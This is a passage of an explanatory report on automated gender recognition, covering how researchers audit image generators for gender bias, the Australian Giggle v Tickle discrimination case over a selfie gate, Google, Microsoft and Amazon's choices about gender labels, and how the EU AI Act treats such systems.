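Naik and Nushi compared the share of women according to their workers' labels with the share according to FairFace's. Across occupations, the correlation between the two shares was 1 for DALL-E 2 and 0.99 for Stable Diffusion. Across personality traits, it was 0.99 for DALL-E 2, and it should have been lower if FairFace's errors had varied much from trait to trait. These correlations do not show that the shares were equal, because a classifier that missed exactly half of the women in every occupation would also have a correlation of 1.

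Some audits use a general model that can describe pictures to label faces as male or female. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) asked one, "Does the person look like a male or a female?" This wording makes clear that the answer is about appearance, but the model needs the same tests as a face classifier.

### Comparing pictures without gender labels

Luccioni and colleagues tried to avoid gender labels. They combined "man", "woman", "non-binary person" and plain "person" with a range of ethnic terms to make 68 prompts, and generated 2,040 pictures with three systems. A neural network turned each picture into a list of numbers, which an algorithm used to sort the pictures into 24 groups by similarity. They then generated pictures of people in 146 occupations and recorded which group each one fell into.

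If most pictures of chief executives fell into groups made up mainly of pictures from "man" prompts, an auditor could conclude that the generator's executives look much like its men, without deciding the gender of any one picture. The groups can also capture combinations of gender and ethnicity that separate counts of each would miss.

The method gives a share of women that can be compared with labour statistics only if someone interprets certain groups as women. Dong and Wang regard that step as a less direct form of gender prediction. Errors can also still vary with the trait, because the network could place unhappy women close to men, just as DeepFace does. The pictures for "non-binary person" show what the generator associates with those words, so they can reveal a stereotype but are not a standard for how non-binary people look.

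In the same paper, Luccioni and colleagues had one program write captions for the occupation pictures and another choose the word that best described the person's appearance. Neither was told to state a gender, but 98 per cent of the captions and 46 per cent of the short answers contained a gendered word. Of the gendered captions of DALL-E 2's pictures, 20 per cent mentioned a woman, while women made up 47 per cent of workers in the labour statistics. Luccioni and colleagues do not assume that the captions describe the pictures correctly. The captioning program behaved much like a binary classifier, except that it could also write "person".

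Other researchers take gender from the prompt. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) generated pictures in threes, from neutral, masculine and feminine versions of the same prompt, and tested whether the neutral picture was more like the masculine one than the feminine one. *Strike a POSE* (2026) wrote "man" or "woman" into every occupation prompt. Designs like the second can show whether a generator draws male and female doctors differently, but not how often it draws a woman when the prompt says only "doctor".

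### The case for two categories

Auditors can reasonably defend using binary classifiers. If three people each labelled Wei and colleagues' 56,000 faces, they would have to make 168,000 judgements, whereas a classifier can repeat the work whenever a company releases a new version of its image generator. Using the same categories as earlier audits also makes results easier to compare. Naik and Nushi accept that two categories leave out non-binary people, but say that binary labels can at least expose the familiar imbalance between men and women. Dong and Wang agree that such counts can be valid for measuring sexism against women, but say the counts fail to capture discrimination against trans and non-binary people.

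Wei and colleagues add that a better classifier would not solve the second problem, and suggest conducting audits with non-binary people. This seems right, since a generated face can look androgynous but belongs to nobody who could identify as non-binary. Non-binary people could instead judge how a generator responds when a prompt mentions them.

The defence depends on how the classifier performs on the prompts under study. Wei and colleagues tested six emotions using 24,000 extra pictures and no human labels for gender, so an auditor with the resources for a large audit can run a similar check. If several people labelled a few hundred of the audit's own pictures, spread across the traits or occupations, their labels would also show whether the generator had drawn what the prompt asked for.

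## Selfie checks at the door of a women-only app: Giggle v Tickle

Giggle for Girls, an Australian social network for women, asked each applicant for a selfie and used AGR software to judge whether the face looked female. Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman, passed this check in February 2021. About seven months later the app's founder, Sall Grover, looked at the same photograph, took Tickle for a man and blocked her. Tickle sued under Australia's Sex Discrimination Act, and the evidence shows in unusual detail how a company ran this kind of check.

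Most of the facts here come from the trial judgment, *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)* (Bromwich, 2024). Grover had the idea for the app after therapy for sexual abuse taught her the value of a support network. She wanted an online refuge where women could find flatmates, work, friends or advice without harassment from men. She had reason to want some kind of check, because soon after a test version appeared in February 2020, before the software was in place, the app received more than 5,000 applications from people whose selfies looked male to her. It is unclear how many of them were trans women. By September 2021 the app had about 20,000 users.

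### What the software decided and what people decided

Grover's father found the software, which came from a company called Kairos and offered "gender detection". Grover told the court that she took "gender" to mean biological sex, and that she thought the software did digitally what people do every day when they perceive someone's sex.

An applicant gave a phone number and took a selfie. If the software classified the face as female, the app let the person in at once. If not, they saw a message to try again, and Giggle received no notice of the refusal. Grover, her mother and a friend later looked through the selfies of admitted users and blocked anyone they took for a man. Bromwich found that Grover probably did nearly all of this herself. Between 50 and 5,000 people tried to join each day, so she worked quickly and probably had a backlog. That would explain why Tickle kept her access for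 so long.

In this second check, a reviewer could notice a man whom the software had admitted, but would learn about a woman it had refused only if she complained. Grover said that when people wrote in, she looked up their selfies and then accepted them, refused them or asked for another picture. She also said that Giggle routinely deleted emails unread, because hundreds or even thousands arrived at a time and most were abuse from men. Giggle therefore could not reliably tell how many women it was turning away.

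Grover set the software to what the judgment calls 94 per cent accuracy. She said this setting made the software less likely to refuse a woman because of a poor selfie, while still rejecting most men. Bromwich accepted that Grover had deliberately set the software below its maximum reliability to err on the side of letting women in.

The description is puzzling, because a customer normally chooses a threshold, and the accuracy then depends on the threshold and the faces. If 94 per cent was really a threshold, the reading that best fits Grover's aim is that the software refused an applicant only when

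p(male) ≥ 0.94

It would then have admitted someone it rated 90 per cent likely to be male. A rule that admitted people only when p(female) ≥ 0.94 would have refused many more women, the opposite of what she wanted. It is unclear from the judgment which rule the software applied.

Tickle had lived as a woman since 2017 and had surgery in 2019, and her birth certificate had recorded her sex as female since September 2020. After her account was blocked, she wrote to Giggle through the app's contact form, but the block also cut off her messages. She then emailed Grover, who apologised, asked for her phone number and offered to look into the problem. When Tickle later telephoned, Grover looked up the selfie and told her own father that a man had called. On his advice, Grover blocked the number.

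### What such a gate does to 10,000 applicants

The error rates of Kairos's software on Giggle's applicants are unknown, but the average rates from the 2019 hashtag test, 1.7 per cent for #woman and 12.7 per cent for #transwoman, can serve as an illustration. Suppose that 9,900 cis women and 100 trans women apply, and that the first rate holds for cis women:

| Applicants | Number | Refused | Admitted |
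|---|---|---|---|
| Cis women | 9,900 | 168 | 9,732 |
| Trans women | 100 | 13 | 87 |

About 93 per cent of the women refused are cis, because far more cis women apply, but a trans woman is about seven times as likely to be refused as a cis woman. The gate might therefore appear to harm mainly cis women if judged by the number of complaints, but mainly trans women if judged by individual risk.

If the gate is meant to admit all women, it makes 181 errors. If it is meant to admit people by sex at birth, as Grover wanted, it is right to refuse the 13 trans women and wrong to admit the other 87, so the total rises to 255 errors. Overall accuracy falls only from 98.2 to 97.4 per cent, although the gate is now wrong about 87 of the 100 trans women.

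Grover's rule would also admit trans men, and she said on appeal that the app was open to them. But at the 2019 rates the gate would refuse about 70% of them, so it would give the wrong result under her rule for most trans men as well as most trans women.

A human reviewer might try to find the 87 trans women among the 9,819 people admitted. Even if she recognised all of them, she would block more cis women than trans women if she misjudged more than 87 of the 9,732 cis women, or 0.9 per cent. That leaves little room for error for someone judging many selfies quickly.

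The selfie check is much better at keeping out cis men. At the 2.4 per cent error rate for pictures tagged #man, about 120 of 5,000 male applicants would get in. A lenient setting like Giggle's would admit more men and refuse fewer women, so the operator has a reason to check admissions by eye.

### From indirect to direct discrimination

The Act prohibits service providers from discriminating on the ground of gender identity. Its definition of gender identity, which Parliament added in 2013, includes a person's "gender-related identity, appearance or mannerisms". LSJ's *Tickle v Giggle*, an article in an Australian law journal, describes the case as the first court test of the 2013 changes.

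Under the Act, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of their gender identity, or because of a characteristic that people with that identity generally have or are generally assumed to have. Indirect discrimination means imposing a condition that disadvantages people with that identity, even if the condition appears neutral.

In August 2024 Bromwich rejected the claim of direct discrimination because Tickle had not proved that Grover knew she was trans. Grover had probably glanced at a selfie and taken her for a man. But Bromwich upheld the claim of indirect discrimination. Giggle required users to look like cis women in their photographs, which disadvantaged trans women, and Grover's ignorance of Tickle's gender identity was no defence. He awarded Tickle 10,000 Australian dollars.

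Both sides appealed. On 15 May 2026, Perry, Abraham and Kennett (2026), in *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle*, dismissed Giggle's appeal and found two acts of direct discrimination against Tickle, the original block and the refusal to readmit her. According to the court's summary, *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (Federal Court of Australia, 2026), both decisions were based on her gender-related appearance in the selfie. The judges doubled the damages to 20,000 dollars, including 8,000 in aggravated damages that took account of Grover's conduct.

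Perry, in separate reasons, held that Tickle did not have to prove Grover knew she was trans. People usually judge a stranger's gender by appearance, and trans people should not have to disclose their identity to gain the law's protection. If knowledge were required, someone who denied that trans women are women could escape liability by saying she had seen only men.

Grover's lawyers argued that she had excluded everyone who looked male, whatever their gender identity, and so had acted on the basis of sex. Whether that argument succeeds depends on whom Tickle is compared with. Grover would also have blocked a cis man, but not a cis woman whose appearance she perceived as female, so she treated Tickle worse only if the comparison is with the cis woman. Perry chose that comparison because comparing Tickle with a cis man would repeat the treatment that the 2013 changes were partly meant to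 prevent.

Someone who believes that Tickle is a man would say this choice assumes the point in dispute. But the judges were applying an Act that already protects gender identity, and they stressed that they had no power to decide whether that law was desirable.

The ruling weakens a common defence of AGR, that it only estimates how a person looks, because excluding a trans woman for how she looks can itself be direct discrimination under this Act. The courts did not have to decide whether a refusal by the software would have been unlawful, since the software had admitted Tickle. The same reasoning would probably apply to a trans woman whom the software refused, because the company chooses the software and acts on its results. It is less clear whether the reasoning would apply to a cis woman, since the court relied on a characteristic that it associated with trans women.

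### The argument for a space defined by sex

Grover holds that sex at birth determines who is a woman and that nobody can change their sex. On this view, an app that admits trans women is no longer women-only. In a report that Giggle used at the trial, Helen Joyce of the British campaign group Sex Matters argued that single-sex spaces in general protect women from assault and harassment and give them privacy, dignity and mutual support. Fourteen witnesses, most of them former users of the app, also wrote about the importance of female-only spaces, and most made clear they meant spaces for people born female.

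Bromwich did not dispute the biology that Giggle's experts described, but he did not find it helpful in interpreting the Act. He held that "sex" in the Act is not limited to biology at birth and can change, and that Tickle's birth certificate was enough to make her legally female. Grover's supporters see this as a denial of fact. ADF International, which backs Grover, refers to Tickle as a man in its statement *Australian court dismisses appeal to uphold biological reality* (2026) and calls the appeal ruling a blow to women-only spaces.

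Grover's main legal argument on appeal relied on the part of the Act that allows "special measures" to achieve real equality between men and women. The Act says that a person who takes such a measure does not discriminate under any of eight listed sections, including the one on gender identity. Read literally, this could mean that a service set up to help women may exclude trans women without breaking the law. The argument did not depend on denying that trans women are women.

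Perry accepted that the words could have this meaning but rejected it because it would also allow a women's swimming class to exclude lesbians, and a landlord who reserved flats for women to exclude those who were breastfeeding. She concluded that a measure for equality between the sexes is a defence only against a claim of sex discrimination. The legal blog post *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (Law and Religion Australia, 2026) objects that Parliament provided a defence against every kind of discrimination claim and that the court chose a less natural reading.

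The swimming class is a strong example but not an exact parallel, because excluding lesbians does nothing for equality between men and women, whereas Grover considered excluding everyone born male to be the purpose of her app. But the Act makes it hard to separate the two cases, because a measure qualifies even if equality is only one of its purposes. On Grover's reading, the organiser of the swimming class could argue that the class as a whole helps women.

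The appeal court did not decide whether the app promoted equality between men and women, or whether "sex" in the Act means sex at birth. Giggle had not relied on the Act's general exemptions, one of which covers services that by their nature can be provided only to one sex. It had also not properly argued at trial that its condition was reasonable, which can be a defence to indirect discrimination.

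Grover then asked the High Court, Australia's highest, for permission to appeal. International Business Times UK's *Female-Only App Founder Launches New Court Fight After Trans Inclusion Ruling* reports that she said she wanted to protect women's access to spaces "based on biological sex, not gender identity". The High Court refused on 10 September 2026, writing that there was "no reason to doubt" the lower court's reading of the rule on special measures.

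That ended the case, but the refusal sets no precedent. According to Law and Religion Australia, the High Court commented only on special measures and could still consider the meaning of "sex" in another case. (The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that "sex" in Britain's Equality Act means biological sex.) The May 2026 ruling still binds lower federal courts. Grover took the app offline in August 2022 and told the trial court that she would not reopen it unless she could lawfully exclude everyone born male.

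### A ticket discount and a data breach

Berlin's public transport company, BVG, also used face analysis to identify women. In March 2019 it marked Equal Pay Day by offering women a 21 per cent discount, roughly the size of Germany's gender pay gap, and used face analysis at ticket machines to decide who qualified. A woman whom a machine took for a man could miss the discount and might feel insulted, but she could still travel, while a man taken for a woman could get a cheaper ticket. At Giggle, a wrong refusal shut a woman out of the service, and a wrong admission let a man into a space that users had been promised would be women-only.

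Tea, an American app on which women exchange warnings about men they have dated, asked applicants for a selfie to show that they were women. In July 2025 a breach exposed about 72,000 of its images, including some 13,000 selfies and identity documents that users had submitted for verification. Storing verification photographs therefore creates a risk even for women whom the app classifies correctly. Giggle also kept its users' selfies, so Grover could look up Tickle's picture months after Tickle had joined.

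### How Keyes's predictions fared

Giggle's gate controlled access to an app, so a refusal did not lead to the kind of confrontation Keyes feared from an alarm at a changing-room door. In other respects the case fits Keyes's prediction well. A company bought AGR to keep men out of a women's space, its founder took "gender" to mean sex, and an operator excluded a trans woman because of her face. Tickle also had great difficulty contesting the decision. Some of the trans people interviewed in 2018 had feared this difficulty with machines, but in Tickle's case it was a person who did not listen.

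The software classified Tickle as female, which matched her self-declared gender and her birth certificate, so it did not make the mistake that Keyes expected. Grover overruled that classification. She excluded trans women deliberately, not through an oversight in the app's design. In a July 2020 blog post, she wrote that she had at first wanted to admit those who had "transitioned", but that the app had excluded all trans women since about June. More accurate software would not have changed that policy, and software that was better at detecting sex at birth would have kept Tickle out from the start.

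The case also complicates Keyes and Creel's later proposal that automated systems should pause so that a person can decide. *Not a giggling matter*, the law firm Sparke Helmore's comment on the case, calls the human in the loop "part of the problem" in its full title. Grover had the same selfie as the software and was answering the same question. A human check adds little protection if the reviewer knows nothing more than the software does, and none for someone the reviewer's own rule excludes.

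Keyes's usual alternative is to ask people their gender. This works well in a survey, where few people have a reason to lie, but a man who wants to get into a women's app can say that he is a woman. Keyes also tells designers to consider whether gender is the information they need. An app could instead remove anyone who harasses other users, but only after someone had been harassed, and this would not give women the space without men that many of Giggle's users wanted.

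An app that wants to admit all women, including trans women, could use the software only to choose which applicants staff talk to. Keyes would still object to using the software for this, but the 168 cis women and 13 trans women in the example could answer before anyone refused them.

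## What companies and European law did about gender labels

Giggle bought its gender check from another company. A supplier can prevent at least some such uses by not selling the software, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon have made different choices about whether to sell it. Campaigners wanted the European Union to ban AGR, but the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not ban it outright.

### Google removes two words

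On 19 February 2020 Google's image-analysis service, Cloud Vision, replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with "person". Cloud Vision had no separate gender classifier to remove. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* give the reason that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance" and cite a company principle against creating or reinforcing unfair bias. They mention no exception for existing customers. Google updated the labelling model in 2020 and again in 2024 without announcing that the old labels would return.

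Google's reason is close to Keyes's claim that software cannot recognise gender, and both are too strong. The commercial services in the 2019 test agreed with the hashtag for about 98 per cent of the pictures tagged #woman and #man, so appearance often indicates gender. But nobody can tell from the picture alone when the inference is wrong.

The reason, that appearance never reveals gender, would rule out inferring anyone's gender, but the principle of avoiding unfair bias would allow Google to restore the labels once they were equally accurate for every group.

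### Microsoft retires a classifier but keeps a use for it

Microsoft sold a gender classifier as part of its Azure Face service. In June 2022 it announced that it would retire the features that inferred emotion, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and make-up. It closed them to new customers on 21 June and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them, according to *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. Microsoft warned that customers could use such predictions to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

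Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, gave another reason in a New York Times report reprinted as Jordan News' *Microsoft plans to eliminate face analysis tools in push for 'responsible AI'* (2022). She said the gender classifier was binary, "and that's not consistent with our values". Adding a third category would answer that complaint, at least nominally, but it would do nothing about discrimination, since a customer can misuse three categories as easily as two.

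Microsoft made the change under new internal rules that require its systems to be valid solutions to the problems they are meant to solve, which is close to requiring construct validity. However, Microsoft (2022) explained the validity problem only for emotions, noting that experts disagree about what an emotion is and that the link between expression and feeling varies between regions and groups. It could have made a similar argument about gender, which people also define in several ways.

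Microsoft's final policy is stricter on gender than on most other features. According to *What is the Azure Face service?*, Microsoft has retired only emotion and gender. Age, smile, facial hair, hair and make-up are "limited", so customers can email the Face team to make a case for using them.

Scheuerman and colleagues wanted companies to label features like beards and make-up instead of gender. A customer with both labels could still build a rough gender classifier from them. In CelebA, the lipstick label alone strongly predicts the "Male" label.

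Microsoft also kept the retired capabilities for its own accessibility products, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes people and surroundings to blind users. A good argument for this exception is that sighted people form an impression of a stranger's gender at a glance, and a blind person may want the same information. The app is then right to report perceived gender, provided it presents it as an impression. Keyes's objection about consent still applies, though no more than it would to a friend who describes the room aloud.

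### Amazon keeps the prediction and adds advice

Amazon still returns a gender for each face. Its older documentation, preserved in RubyDoc.info's *Class*, called this the "gender of the face" and gave no guidance on its use. AWS's *FaceDetail* now calls it the "predicted gender". AWS also warns, as described earlier, that customers should use the prediction for totals and not for decisions about individuals.

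A developer could easily miss the warning, because the entry for gender in the list of face attributes is a single sentence with no caution. The entry for emotions does include a caution, that a person with a sad face may not be sad. AWS does not return gender by default, so a customer has to request the full set of attributes, but AWS does not require a special application as Microsoft does.

Amazon also leaves it entirely to customers to follow its advice. To limit the feature to totals, the company could return only the number of faces classified as female in a batch of pictures. Instead, it returns a label and a confidence score for every face. Amazon gives this advice without explaining why it kept the feature.

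### Whether the research changed anyone's mind

In these statements, none of the three companies cited Keyes, the 2019 test or any other study of gender recognition. Google referred to its own principle. Microsoft said it had worked with "internal and external researchers", but did not name them.

In the same announcement, Microsoft acknowledged that an academic study had influenced its work on speech-to-text. The March 2020 study had found error rates nearly twice as high for some Black speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft said its own testing had not covered enough varieties of speech, and that it had then hired a sociolinguist and set out to collect more data. It gave no similar account of what influenced its approach to gender.

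VentureBeat's article on Google's decision, *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API to avoid bias*, mentions the 2019 test, but it was the reporter who connected the two. Google made its decision a few months after the test, so the test may have influenced it, or the timing may have been a coincidence. Scheuerman told VentureBeat that he thought Google was trying to set itself apart from its competitors.

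Commercial motives may have mattered too. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suggested to the New York Times that some face-analysis features were not very valuable, and that people objected to them more because they felt "more visceral" than other dubious AI. He expected companies to keep targeted advertising, which also profiles people, because it was a "cash cow". Microsoft could not say how many customers used the features it was retiring, but if few did, it lost little revenue by giving them up (Jordan News carried both Narayanan's and Microsoft's remarks).

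### Gender without a gender field

Software can still infer gender after a company deletes its gender field, because many of the ordinary words used in image labels and captions are gendered. VentureBeat noted that Microsoft's system could label someone a waitress or a "military woman". Google gave "man" and "woman" as examples of the labels it was removing, but it is unclear from the announcement whether it also removed words like "waitress" or "bride".

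Captions present the same problem. Microsoft's current captioning service describes a whole picture in a sentence. It uses "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" by default, but customers can set an option that replaces these words with "person". *Image Analysis with Azure Computer Vision 4.0 Captioning and Dense Captioning* (Retkowsky, 2023), a Microsoft employee's presentation of the service, described the option as a choice about whether to enable "probabilistic gender inference". The presentation dates from March 2023, three months before the last customers lost the gender classifier in Azure Face.

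In some ways a caption is a worse source of gender information than the classifier was, because its confidence score covers the whole sentence. Microsoft's sample output is "a man pointing at a screen", with a confidence of 0.489, and a customer cannot tell whether the uncertainty is about the man, the pointing or the screen. Anyone can still classify people by gender by searching thousands of captions for "man" and "woman".

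Microsoft's *Overview* of automatic image descriptions acknowledges that captions occasionally contain errors such as calling "a male-identifying person" a woman. This wording makes self-declared gender the standard for a correct caption. But a picture rarely shows how someone identifies, so neither Microsoft nor its customers can count these errors without asking the people in the pictures. Microsoft recommends its newer software because it supports gender-neutral captions, but customers have to turn them on.

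Captioning software learns gendered words because developers train it on pictures paired with text, and people who describe pictures usually mention gender. The captioning program in *Stable Bias*, for example, used gendered words in nearly all its captions without being told to. These words are hard to remove because the network learns to use "woman" in the same way as it learns to use "screen", and it has no separate part for gender that an engineer could delete. Replacing the word afterwards changes the caption, but the network may still distinguish the people it would have called women from those it would have called men.

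Users can simply ask a general-purpose multimodal model, which accepts pictures or sound as well as text, what gender a person is. The answer depends on how the developer has trained the model to respond. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a document on the model's safety testing, lists gender identity among the things the model should not infer from a speaker's voice. In the 2026 test mentioned earlier, the audio version consistently declined to answer.

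In two of the 2025 studies of generated images mentioned earlier, general vision models readily assigned genders to the figures when researchers gave the models a list of options. But the figures were not real people, and a chatbot might respond differently to a user's photograph of a stranger.

The wording of the question also matters. A model can reasonably answer that most people would take someone for a woman but decline to answer what the person's gender is. The same model may still write "she is holding an umbrella" when the user then asks it to describe the scene.

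### Where gender falls under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates "biometric categorisation", which means assigning people to categories based on biometric data such as a face or voice. Recital 16, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists sex as one of the possible categories, along with age, hair colour, tattoos, religion and others. AGR from faces or voices is therefore biometric categorisation, even if the seller says that it estimates only perceived gender. Software that infers gender from written names is not biometric categorisation, because a written name is not biometric data. The rules also do not cover labels on generated faces, because those faces belong to no real person.

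The definition exempts a feature that is purely ancillary to another commercial service and, for technical reasons, cannot work without it. One of the recital's examples is a filter that shows online shoppers how a product would look on them.

Three sets of rules could apply to the systems that remain:

| Rule | Does it cover AGR from faces or voices? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring certain traits | No | 2 February 2025 |
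| Duties for high-risk systems | Unclear | 2 December 2027 |
| Duty to inform people | Yes | 2 August 2026 |

The ban covers systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, sexual orientation, sex life, religion, philosophical or political views, or trade union membership, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Gender and sex are not on the list. *EU AI Act unpacked #28*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) confine the ban to the listed traits. A company therefore may not sell software that infers from a face that someone is a lesbian, but the ban does not stop it from selling software that infers she is a woman.

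The ban's list also omits gender identity. Some of the trans people interviewed in 2018 feared that officials would use AGR to find them. If software claimed to detect from faces who is trans, a court would have to stretch the phrase "sex life or sexual orientation" to apply the ban, although data protection law could still restrict the software.

Whether AGR counts as high-risk is less clear. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes or characteristics", as quoted in the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines. Sex is a protected characteristic in European equality law. But Recital 54 refers more narrowly to the characteristics that data protection law treats as sensitive, which include neither sex nor gender. A recital helps to interpret the Act but cannot override it, so both readings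 are arguable.

Whether AGR counts as high-risk matters because the maker of a high-risk system must state how accurate the system is and use training and test data that are representative and, as far as possible, free of errors for its intended purpose. To do either for AGR, a company would have to decide which fact its labels record, and an unexplained "Male" label like CelebA's would hardly be enough. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a minor or preparatory task, but Addleshaw Goddard reports that these exemptions are narrow under the draft guidelines.

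The high-risk duties for uses on this list were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

AGR clearly falls under the duty to inform people. An organisation that uses a biometric categorisation system must tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating, with an exception for some lawful police uses. This would have made little difference at Giggle, where applicants took a selfie to show that they were women. It would matter more for a billboard that chooses advertisements by gender, because passers-by have no other way of knowing that it is classifying them. The duty does not by itself give anyone the right to refuse classification or correct the result.

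### The campaign for a ban

The campaigners had wanted much more. In April 2021, shortly before the Commission published its first draft of the Act, the digital rights group Access Now and the LGBT+ organisation All Out called for a ban on automated recognition of gender and sexual orientation. More than 60 organisations signed a letter to the Commission. They argued that nobody can read either trait from a face or a voice, that the software would misgender trans and non-binary people in particular, and that governments hostile to them could use it for surveillance.

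The Commission's draft listed sex as an example of a biometric category, but required little more than telling people about the system. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion on the draft. They called for a ban on AI that uses biometrics to sort people by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or any other ground on which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination.

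In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban that would have included gender. The final text, which Parliament negotiated with the member states, bans inferring sexual orientation, as the campaigners wanted, but not inferring gender.

Supporters of regulation can point out that the uses of AGR differ too much for a single rule. An app that tells a blind person "a woman is waving at you" has little in common with an alarm on a changing-room door. A general ban would stop both unless lawmakers wrote exceptions, which would require them to foresee every use worth protecting. Regulation lets lawmakers keep the useful applications and impose duties on the rest.

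Auditors need to know who is a woman to test whether software treats women worse than men, so a ban on inferring gender might also hinder research on discrimination. Lawmakers could have reduced this problem by applying the existing ban's exception for labelling lawfully acquired datasets. Freshfields gives the example of sorting medical images by skin colour to make diagnoses more accurate. Auditors can also ask people their gender, which gives them better labels.

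The case for a ban is strongest where software decides who may enter a place or use a service. Telling a trans man that a camera will classify his gender doesn't make the classification more likely to be right, and he may have no other way to get in. A ban limited to such decisions would not have covered Seeing AI. Amazon now recommends that customers not use predicted gender to decide who gets access to a service, and the ban would have made that a legal requirement.
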